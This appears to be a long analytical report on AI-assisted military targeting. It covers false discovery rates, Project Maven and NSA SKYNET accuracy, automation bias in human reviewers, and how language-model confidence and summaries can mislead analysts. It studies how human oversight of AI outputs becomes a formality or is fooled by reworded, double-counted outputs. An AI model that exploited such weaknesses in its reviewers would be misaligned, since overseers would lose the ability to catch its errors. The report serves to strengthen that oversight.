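If half of the 100,000 buildings were military, the same detector would produce 45,000 correct flags and 500 false ones, so only 1.1 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If only 100 were military, it would produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, and 92 per cent would be wrong. On a battlefield full of tanks, the share of non-military objects flagged and the share of flags that are wrong may be close enough that nobody notices when people confuse them. The two rates are far apart in a city where a few workshops are hidden among thousands of ordinary buildings.

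The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced an extreme version of this problem when it searched mobile phone records in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, reports a false positive rate of 0.18 per cent at a setting that missed half of the couriers. The agency's analysts then ran their classifiers on more than 55 million phone identifiers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this rate would produce about 99,000 false hits. NSA analysts found that extra training data reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent, but that would still produce about 4,400 false hits. If there were 1,000 couriers (an invented number) and the classifier found 500 of them, about nine out of ten hits would be wrong.

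The slides concern whom to watch, and they don't establish that anyone launched a strike because of a score. They name an Al Jazeera reporter, Ahmed Zaidan, whom the analysis labelled a member of a terrorist group because he had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. A journalist who covers militants may travel much as a courier does.

### What another reviewer adds

Reviewers also reject some real targets. If the reviewer in the example city wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true flags, 855 true flags and 495 false ones remain, so 63 per cent of the remaining flags are right, up from 48 per cent. The effect of adding a second reviewer with the same rates depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

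| Flags remaining after | True | False | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| One reviewer | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Two reviewers with independent errors | 812 | 248 | 77% |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating the first's verdicts | 855 | 495 | 63% |

The detector gives 900 true flags and 990 false ones, so the odds that a flag is true are 0.91 to 1. If the reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and 50 per cent of the false ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. A reviewer of any rank who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

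The benefit shrinks with each reviewer. The first removes 495 false flags and loses 45 real targets. A fifth independent reviewer would remove only 31 false flags and lose 37 real targets, although about 96 per cent of the remaining flags would then be right. The fifth review could still be worthwhile, because bombing a civilian building by mistake may be much worse than missing a military one. Under Wolf's reading of "feasible", a commander would have to weigh these numbers.

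All of this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that if the first reviewer passes a false flag, the second is no more likely than usual to pass it too. Two reviewers can make the same errors even if they never speak to each other. If a bakery looks like a drone workshop in the satellite image, it will probably look like one to both of them. The second reviewer may therefore catch few of the false flags that the first one missed.

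An army can test whether two reviewers miss the same errors by planting flags it knows to be false and giving them to both reviewers separately. If each reviewer passes half of the false flags and their errors are independent, both should pass the same flag about a quarter of the time. If both pass the same flag 45 per cent of the time, the second reviewer catches few of the errors the first misses. A second reviewer could also do better than independence predicts by looking for what the first tends to miss. For example, someone with a current business register may be most useful where the imagery is misleading.

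### Reviewers who share a database

Now suppose that 396 of the 990 false flags come from an old database that still lists buildings as barracks although the army has sold them. Every reviewer consults and trusts this database, so none of them can catch these errors. Each reviewer still catches half of all the false flags when tested alone, because they catch five out of six of the other 594.

After two reviewers, about 412 false flags remain instead of 248, and 66 per cent of flags are right instead of 77. A third reviewer slightly lowers the share of right flags, because hardly any catchable errors are left and the reviewer still rejects 5 per cent of the real targets. The 396 buildings would still be wrongly flagged after a hundred such reviews. Checking the database against a recent photograph could remove those flags, and so could a single reviewer who didn't use the database.

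Old data may have had this effect in the US strike on the school at Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that US Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Anyone who checked the coordinates against that intelligence would have found that they matched.

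### Setting a stricter threshold

An army can also reduce false flags by setting a stricter threshold for the detector. At Wolf's full-match threshold, 99 per cent of flags are right, but half of the targets are missed. In the example city, the detector would then flag 500 military buildings and about five civilian ones. Compared with the original setting, it would wrongly flag 985 fewer civilian buildings but miss another 400 military ones.

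Those 400 matter because a missile launcher that nobody finds can still fire. Eight independent reviewers working on the original 1,890 flags would end up with a similar share of correct flags and keep nearly 600 of the real targets. But no army is likely to have eight sources of evidence that all fail independently, or the time to consult them. The threshold removes flags before anyone reviews them, so it also cuts the number to review from 1,890 to 505.

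But it cannot remove a false flag with a top score. A bakery that fully matches the features of a drone workshop will be among the five. A sensible combination may be a fairly strict threshold followed by one check against evidence the detector never had.

### What published accuracy figures show

To apply these formulas to a real system, an army needs the system's error rates. The public figures are few and old, and most give a single number for "accuracy", usually the share of all answers that are right. That number can be almost meaningless when targets are rare. The detector in the example classifies 98.9 per cent of the buildings correctly, slightly less than the 99 per cent that a broken detector would get right by never flagging anything.

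The earliest figures come from Project Maven's first months in the field. In December 2017 the Maven team sent an algorithm to the Middle East to identify people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones. After a week of combat trials it was about 80 per cent accurate, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Katrina Manson's book on the project that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

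These two reports may not conflict. The places were different, and a system can classify most things correctly even when most of its detections are wrong, as in the example city. The Somalia system was still of some use. Kraus adds that during one live raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that raises many false flags can help people search, as long as they treat each flag as a reason to look.

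In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its reported confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, attributed it to unsuitable training data.

The most quoted Maven figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Livingstone, Maven correctly identified roughly 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison shows that people make many mistakes too. But it doesn't give the false discovery rate, and a commander can't use it to judge how well an analyst catches Maven's errors, which is a different task from identifying objects unaided.

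No newer public accuracy figure for Maven has turned up. CSIS reported in 2026 that the system had by all accounts improved dramatically, but gave no error rates. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run much of Maven's computer vision, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Both may well be right, and the 2024 figures are probably a poor guide to today's models, but neither claim establishes how often those models err.

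Classified files may contain better figures. In August 2024 NGA launched a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes the programme as an attempt to set a government standard for assessing robustness and reliability.

### Why a good test result may not travel

A detector that did well in one war can do badly in the next, even if nobody changes the software. Targets may be rarer, which raises the false discovery rate as in the formula above, or they may look different. Shelby Pierson, formerly NGA's director for analysis, points out that adversaries modify their equipment and use camouflage and deception, so models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, adds that targeting needs finer distinctions than general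 analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

Camouflage mainly increases the number of missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged.

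Civilian life also differs from place to place. Wolf describes software trained where most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target, and then wrongly flag more civilians in a region where civilians also belong to the first group. It is also harder to tell a courier from the people he lives among than from random phone users. According to NSA slides, the agency's early experiments had error rates of 10 to 20 per cent, but the results were "much worse" when the non-targets were phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

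The NSA test also rested on very few examples, just seven known couriers. The analysts trained the classifier on six, checked whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 random phones, and repeated this for each courier. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the method "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the algorithm. A critic quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* thought the algorithm was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

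Pierson recommends continuously retraining and validating models across sensors, conditions and time, with plenty of negative examples (images of things that are not targets). She blames much of the difficulty on secrecy rules, which often keep developers from the images they need, and on procurement, whose approval processes freeze a model at the version that passed. She also wants the United States to field these systems much faster and make machine detection the default. Faster fielding is compatible with her recommendation only if the retraining and testing happen just as fast.

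If a force arriving in a new theatre checked a random sample of 100 flags by other means, it could estimate the example detector's false discovery rate to within about ten percentage points. Estimating how many targets the detector misses is much harder. The 100 missed military buildings are among more than 98,000 buildings that it did not flag, so an analyst would have to examine nearly 1,000 of those, on average, to find one missed target.

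### The time each check takes

People cannot do the whole search themselves. A Maxar executive quoted by CSIS said one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of imagery from the company's satellites. Software has to make the first pass, and the number of people available limits how many of its flags can get a real check.

Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a possible target independently by finding a recent photograph, looking at a second source and writing down the result. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, on some days 70 of them. One person could check that many in a 12-hour shift. The corps's record was 267 in a day, which would take four people to check.

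The volume may since have grown far beyond that. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Ten-minute checks on 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or 70 people working 12-hour shifts. A second independent check would nearly double the staff needed. With 14 people, each target would get two minutes. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

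If the staff doesn't grow with the number of flags, reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors. One officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace leaves no time to check a second source.

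## Whether human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

An officer who accepts every recommendation has formally approved every target, but the log of those decisions won't show whether the officer was ever in a position to refuse. Witnesses raised this problem in Washington on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they told members of Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI shapes. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none appeared for the armed forces. Testing their concern requires evidence about what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

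Psychologists call the main danger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that deserves trust.

People have died both when crews relied on faulty automation and when they rejected correct output. In 2003, faults in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews' established practice of relying on the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian,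 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

A reviewer can only really disagree with five things in place:

1. time to look at something besides the recommendation;
2. access to the underlying data, ideally including data the software didn't use;
3. the competence to read those data and to know where the software tends to fail;
4. the authority to reject the output, or to hold it while someone looks further;
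5. no penalty for the delay.

Much of this list also appears in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which calls for time to deliberate, a second source to check the output against, and a practical ability to disregard it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more abstract set of four conditions from earlier research. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, self-control, and the motivation to do the job well. Self-control is a useful addition because a reviewer eleven hours into a shift may have everything on the list above and still be too tired to use it.

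Take the bakery that the software flags as a drone workshop, and give the reviewer the complete file but only thirty seconds. The file contains a satellite image, vehicle movements and, several screens down, a public business listing. She has time to look at the image, which seems suspicious, and to press a button. The listing that would save the bakery may as well not exist. (Some press reports describe reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong.)

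A reviewer who has a whole afternoon but sees only the words "drone workshop" and a score of 95 has nothing to examine. The ICRC describes this situation, in which software merges many steps of analysis into a single output and leaves the user to decide only whether to rely on the system. More time won't help the reviewer unless he also has the authority to request the imagery.

So if any one of the five conditions is completely missing, the others can't make up for it, and the review becomes a formality. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Such oversight may be worse than having no reviewer, because everyone else will assume that somebody checked.

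The penalty for delay is the easiest condition to overlook because it rarely appears in written procedures. Kahn and colleagues cite research that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If a screen moves each target forward by default, overriding it looks like the action, so a reviewer may expect less blame for letting a mistake through than for holding up a target that turns out to be a real launcher. Requiring a written reason for approvals as well as rejections would make the two choices more equal.

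### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the largest experiment on this problem in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's distinguishing features to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then faced ten test images. They had seven or ten seconds for each image, and parts of the aircraft were hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received advice labeled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and they could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong.

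Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more likely to follow its advice, and a half-day training course for military reviewers could have the same effect.

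Switching isn't the same as automation bias, though, because half of the advice was right. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when a coin toss would give 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main test included only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could find the right answer from the image. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group (15.0 to 21.3).

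These figures leave out a large group of errors. Participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI couldn't switch to its answer, so they didn't count as biased, even though the wrong recommendation got through. The share of wrong recommendations that get through is a more useful measure for protecting a civilian site such as a bakery. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, they started out wrong 23 per cent of the time and switched to the AI's wrong answer another 8 per cent of the time, so about 31 per cent of its wrong recommendations got through. The same estimate for the comparison group, who were right in 52 per cent of practice rounds, is about 66 per cent. The real figures may be higher, since practice had no time limit.

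Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets failing to follow correct AI advice in 44 per cent of all AI-advised rounds. This finding is probably an artefact. Only about half of those rounds carried correct advice, so the figure implies that cadets failed to follow correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. Most of them must already have had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

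The difference between cadets and the public is better supported, and it remained after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. Training could plausibly explain it, but the experiment didn't test training. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and they answered three years after the public, when far more people had used AI.

The participants' task is fairly close to positive identification under time pressure. It is much less like vetting, because in the easier rounds the picture showed the correct answer, whereas in the bakery example the picture supports the software's mistake. The participants also had no commander waiting and no lives at stake.

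The reviewers probably also looked better because the adviser was wrong half the time, which gave them plenty of reasons to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A good targeting system is rarely wrong, so reviewers are more likely to have stopped looking for errors when it makes one.

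### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed serving officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint survey, an experiment in which people answer questions about hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can infer which features matter. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

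Lushenko's survey of service members' willingness to work alongside AI on the battlefield varied nine attributes, according to the Modern War Institute's version of *Trust but verify*. Service members generally doubted the merits of such partnerships in a hypothetical war against a near-equal adversary. Lushenko (2024) wrote in the Brookings version that any trust they had depended on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and how well regulators oversee them.

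These officers are much closer than cadets to the people who approve strikes, but the surveys are further from the task because they didn't test whether the officers would catch a wrong recommendation. Someone can say in a survey that AI needs careful oversight and still accept a recommendation without checking it when tired.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko wrote that officers may approve systems they distrust, and called this a serious problem. An officer's approval therefore isn't good evidence that the officer trusts the system, and scepticism alone won't stop a bad recommendation.

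### Checking what a language model wrote

The adviser in the aircraft task gave a one-word answer, but intelligence staffs increasingly read paragraphs, which can mislead by leaving things out. Kahn and colleagues' design couldn't test whether people notice omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

In a civilian study, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee OpenAI's o4-mini as it graded student tests. The overseers had a sample solution and 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as working out where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

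The workshops were meant to help design better screens, and they don't provide a detection rate. Grading resembles checking an AI summary more than aircraft spotting does, since the reviewer reads text and judges whether the machine understood it. But a grader has an answer key, while an all-source analyst checking a summary of forty reports has to open the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

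### Remedies

An analyst could study the bakery and write down what it is before seeing the software's label. Both aircraft experiments used this order, so they show how many people abandon a right answer even after committing to it. They can't show whether judging first is better, because no participant saw the AI's answer first. The support for judging first comes from wider research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

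Judging first is difficult in practice if analysts only receive buildings that the software has flagged, because they know its recommendation before they open the file. The queue would have to include ordinary buildings as well, which means more work. Just Security warns that relying on AI can erode people's skills, and judging first might help analysts keep theirs, because they would practise forming their own view of each building.

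**Showing contrary evidence.** The screen could display the bakery's business listing next to its score, or a warning that the software does badly with low concrete buildings. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), survey respondents with military expertise wanted to understand a system's decision logic and favoured systems that warn their human teammates when failure is likely. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't establish that the warnings work.

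The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, even though the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The label therefore changed their answers without making them more accurate. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in real life. An on-screen note about how thoroughly a supplier has tested its product could have the same effect as the label. Romeo and Conti's review also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

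**Planting known errors.** Planted false flags can show how many errors a single reviewer catches, as well as whether two reviewers miss the same ones. The aircraft experiments in effect used this method, and researchers showed that it can measure future officers' performance. They haven't shown that it makes a working targeting cell more alert.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the software's real mistakes. An obvious error, such as a school labelled as a tank, would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Each planted error also needs a hidden tag that blocks it from reaching a strike list.

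A second team could be assigned to make the best case that the building is a bakery. It would search for evidence that a busy reviewer has no reason to look for, which makes it one of the few remedies suited to an error that looks convincing. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks suggests giving the job to AI, as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, but it reports no trial results. A second AI that uses the same data as the first would probably make the same mistakes.

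Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches for patterns over days or weeks. Their framework comes from civilian research and uses radiology as an example. For targeting, the simplest pattern to watch is the share of recommendations each reviewer rejects.

A very low rejection rate does not by itself show how well a reviewer catches false flags. A reviewer who rejects ten of 1,000 flags may have caught every false one if there were only ten, but caught at most 5 per cent of them if there were 200. The log would look the same in both cases. A low rate is also expected at a late stage of review if earlier reviewers caught most of the false flags.

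A reviewer can't have caught more errors than the number of flags they rejected, so the rejection rate sets an upper limit on the errors caught. Once a force has measured the false discovery rate on a random sample, a rejection rate below it can prove that the review is failing. Without that sample, a low rate is only a reason to ask questions. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, and if a unit set a quota for rejections, its reviewers would soon meet it by rejecting whichever targets were quickest to reject.

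### When people and software do better together

The *War on the Rocks* essay argues against treating human review as the safe option. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely reported for the US war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. The essay concludes that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at that speed and should redesign it with AI's help, for instance by having software find relevant precedents or flag a strike that would anger an ally. The 86-second figure applies only if one person makes every decision in sequence, so ten officers dividing the work would have over 14 minutes for each strike. But the essay is right that human review isn't necessarily safe, since people working without AI also kill civilians by mistake, and unaided analysts made many errors in the Pentagon's comparison with Maven.

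The essay concedes that software can determine which options a commander sees, that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved, and that automation bias will grow as AI improves. It treats these as design requirements. That is fair, but a designer needs to know when a person and a machine together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both as the most demanding standard of oversight, because the reviewer has to step in when the output is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

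When there are only two possible answers, software improves a person's judgement if it leads them to change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Horowitz and Kahn report results for participants with low confidence in their own ability. Among those who knew little about AI, about half of the changes prompted by AI were improvements, which is no gain. Among those who knew the most, the share was nearly 70 per cent.

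The same test applies to what a reviewer adds to the software. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, a reviewer who catches half of the errors but wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct outputs fixes ten and spoils four, leaving 86 right. If the software improves until 95 are right, the same reviewer fixes 2.5 and spoils 4.75, leaving about 93 right, which is fewer than without the review.

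Accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though an army can reconsider a target after wrongly rejecting it but can't undo the bombing of a bakery. By that measure alone, an army should drop its reviewers once the software gets good enough. In the second case, though, the reviewer spares two or three civilian buildings for every five real targets he or she wrongly rejects. Many commanders would accept that tradeoff in a city, but fewer would if the targets were launchers about to fire.

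## Model scores, probability, confidence and weight

A reviewer who lets an output through still has to tell the next reader how far to believe it. Suppose a model labelled the long vehicle under a tree a missile launcher, with a score of 0.92. The score, probability, confidence and weight all matter here, and they are easy to confuse.

- **Model score:** the number the software attaches to its output, here 0.92.
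- **Probability:** how likely a particular statement is to be true, such as "the vehicle in this image is a launcher".
- **Analytic confidence:** how sound the basis for that probability is.
- **Weight:** how far the output moves the judgement in the whole assessment, for example on whether the site is a launch position.

Only the score comes with the output. The analyst has to work out the rest.

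### From a score to a probability

A score can be treated as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that should be right 80 per cent of the time when it assigns 80 per cent.

To check this for the launcher, the analyst needs a record of earlier outputs that someone later confirmed or refuted. Suppose the record has 200 cases with scores near 0.92 and similar terrain, sensors and weather, and the model was right in 140 of them. The figure to report is about 70 per cent (140 ÷ 200).

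The Brier score measures how much better the corrected figure is. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, so lower is better. Over these 200 cases, a stated probability of 0.92 gives a Brier score of 0.26, and 0.70 gives 0.21. A model that gave 0.50 every time would score 0.25, slightly better than the one that gave 0.92.

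With 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 63 to 76 per cent. If the record had only 20 cases, 14 of them right, the estimate would still be 70 per cent, but the range would be roughly 48 to 85. Counting only cases with the same sensor, season and tree cover may leave an analyst with just 20. Accepting looser matches gives a bigger sample, but some of those cases may come from open desert and be no guide to accuracy on vehicles under trees.

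The 70 per cent also depends on how common launchers were among the vehicles in the record, for the same reason that a detector's false discovery rate does. If launchers are rarer in this district, 70 per cent is too high. The figure also applies only to the time the image was taken. The commander needs to know the probability that a launcher is there now, which is lower if the image is nine days old and launchers move every few days.

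Engineers can correct a network's scores with temperature scaling, a common method that divides the raw outputs by a constant before converting them into scores. They choose the constant that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. The correction may fail when new cases differ from that set, for example because the enemy has changed its camouflage.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for sorting outputs. If 70 per cent of a model's labels are right, the model could attach 0.70 to every label and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't show which labels needed checking.

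### The British and American scales

Intelligence analysts usually report probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, which ties each term to a numerical range. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

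| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
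| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

On both scales, 70 per cent is "likely". An analyst who mistook the score for a 92 per cent probability would write "very likely" using the US scale. The UK scale has no term for 92 per cent, which falls in a gap between "highly likely" and "almost certain".

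The two scales also use different terms for the same probability. An American analyst would call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". A British officer who reads "unlikely" in an American report may therefore take the threat less seriously than its author meant.

### Confidence in the basis

The UK government uses a separate Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low to describe how sound and stable the basis of a judgement is. Analysts choose the rating with an evaluation tool that covers the information and sources, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. A short statement with the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it.

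The rating for the launcher would probably be low because the only image is nine days old, branches hide half of the vehicle, nothing corroborates the label, and launchers move. A record of 200 past cases makes the 70 per cent a better estimate of what the image shows, but it doesn't help estimate whether the vehicle is still there.

High confidence doesn't require a high probability. Suppose analysts have watched a launcher for three months and know that its crew parks it each night in one of two sheds, apparently at random. They can say with high confidence that the probability of it being in the north shed tonight is 50 per cent.

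Directive 203 requires American analysts to explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for the judgement. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A compliant entry might read: "The vehicle photographed on 3 May is likely to be a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one partly obscured image and no other source supports it."

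Confidence ratings have critics inside the intelligence agencies. In a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released, researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote that the agencies had never settled what confidence levels mean. Most agreed on three levels but not on how to choose between them. All put the most emphasis on source quality, while some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The 2007 version of Directive 203 had required confidence levels without defining them, and the 2015 revision separated them from likelihood but didn't end the confusion.

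The researchers object more fundamentally that the same factors determine both probability and confidence. They find it plausible for an analyst to write that one country will "probably" invade another and to have moderate confidence in that judgement. But they call it nonsensical to write that the country will "almost certainly" invade with only low confidence, since weak evidence can't justify near certainty. An analyst who turned a model score of 0.97 into "almost certain" and then rated the evidence as poor would produce that combination.

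This is a good reason to work out the probability properly, but not to abandon confidence ratings, which can still show how easily a judgement might change. A fresh photograph could move the launcher judgement from 70 per cent to almost zero, while another night of watching the two sheds would hardly change the 50 per cent. The written explanation probably helps the reader more than the rating, because a commander can't tell from "low" alone that one new photograph might settle the matter.

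### Weight, and counting the same output twice

The weight of an output depends on how much more often it appears when a statement is true than when it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the output if the statement is true ÷ probability of the output if it is false

The analyst multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the odds after seeing the output. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a site is a launch position, or odds of 1 to 1. A model then flags the site, and past tests show that it flags 80 per cent of launch positions and 20 per cent of similar sites that are something else. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80 per cent.

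If the analyst had started at 10 per cent, the same flag, with the same weight, would have raised the probability to only 31 per cent. The detector in the example city had a ratio of 90, yet fewer than half of its flags were right, because the odds started at 1 to 99. An output with a ratio of 1 has no weight, even if its score is high.

Suppose an imagery report describes the flagged site as a probable launch position. The next day, a language model summarises all reporting on the district and, drawing on the imagery report, mentions a launch position there. The all-source analyst now has two documents that agree but only one piece of evidence, so her estimate should stay at 80 per cent. If she treats the documents as independent, she multiplies the odds by 4 twice and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A third document that repeats the flag would bring her to 98 per cent, which is "almost certain"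 on either national scale.

To avoid this, the analyst has to ask how much the second document adds once she knows about the first. A copy adds nothing, so its ratio is 1. A report by a colleague who studied the same image without seeing the flag adds something, but less than a report from a separate source would. If the colleague's report has a ratio of 1.5, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and the probability to 86 per cent.

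Analysts mistakenly counted one source as several long before AI, for example when one informant talked to two agencies. Software could make this mistake more common, because one output can enter many documents and a language model can reword it each time, which hides the common origin. If each output had an identifier that stayed with every sentence relying on it, the person responsible for the output's weight could trace the repeats.

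Directive 203 already encourages analysts to explain which sources matter most to their key judgements. For an AI output, the clearest way may be to state the judgement with and without it: 80 per cent with the flag, 50 per cent without. The commander would then know how much depends on the software. (The term "weight" can mislead here, because British guidance uses it for how much a reader should rely on the whole assessment.)

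Ratings of individual sources can also hide double counting. The Admiralty Code, which Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) trace to the 1940s, rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. Information gets the top credibility rating when independent sources confirm it, so an AI output repeated in three documents could earn that rating by mistake. NATO's SAS-114 research group, which studied how intelligence staffs assess and communicate uncertainty, criticised such scales for vague terms like "usually reliable", which users can interpret differently. A single reliability grade also suits an AI system badly, because the same model may be excellent at recognising tanks in open country but poor at recognising lorries under trees.

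### The confidence that language models state

A language model usually gives a confidence level if an analyst asks for one. Michael and colleagues tested how reliable these levels are, using 11 models from 2025 or earlier and six sets of questions. The models gave an average confidence of 88 per cent in their preferred answers, which were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

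In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34 per cent on average, but the true probability was about 10 per cent. Across the whole set, the average calibration error was about 4 percentage points for the models marketed as reasoning models and 15 for the chat models.

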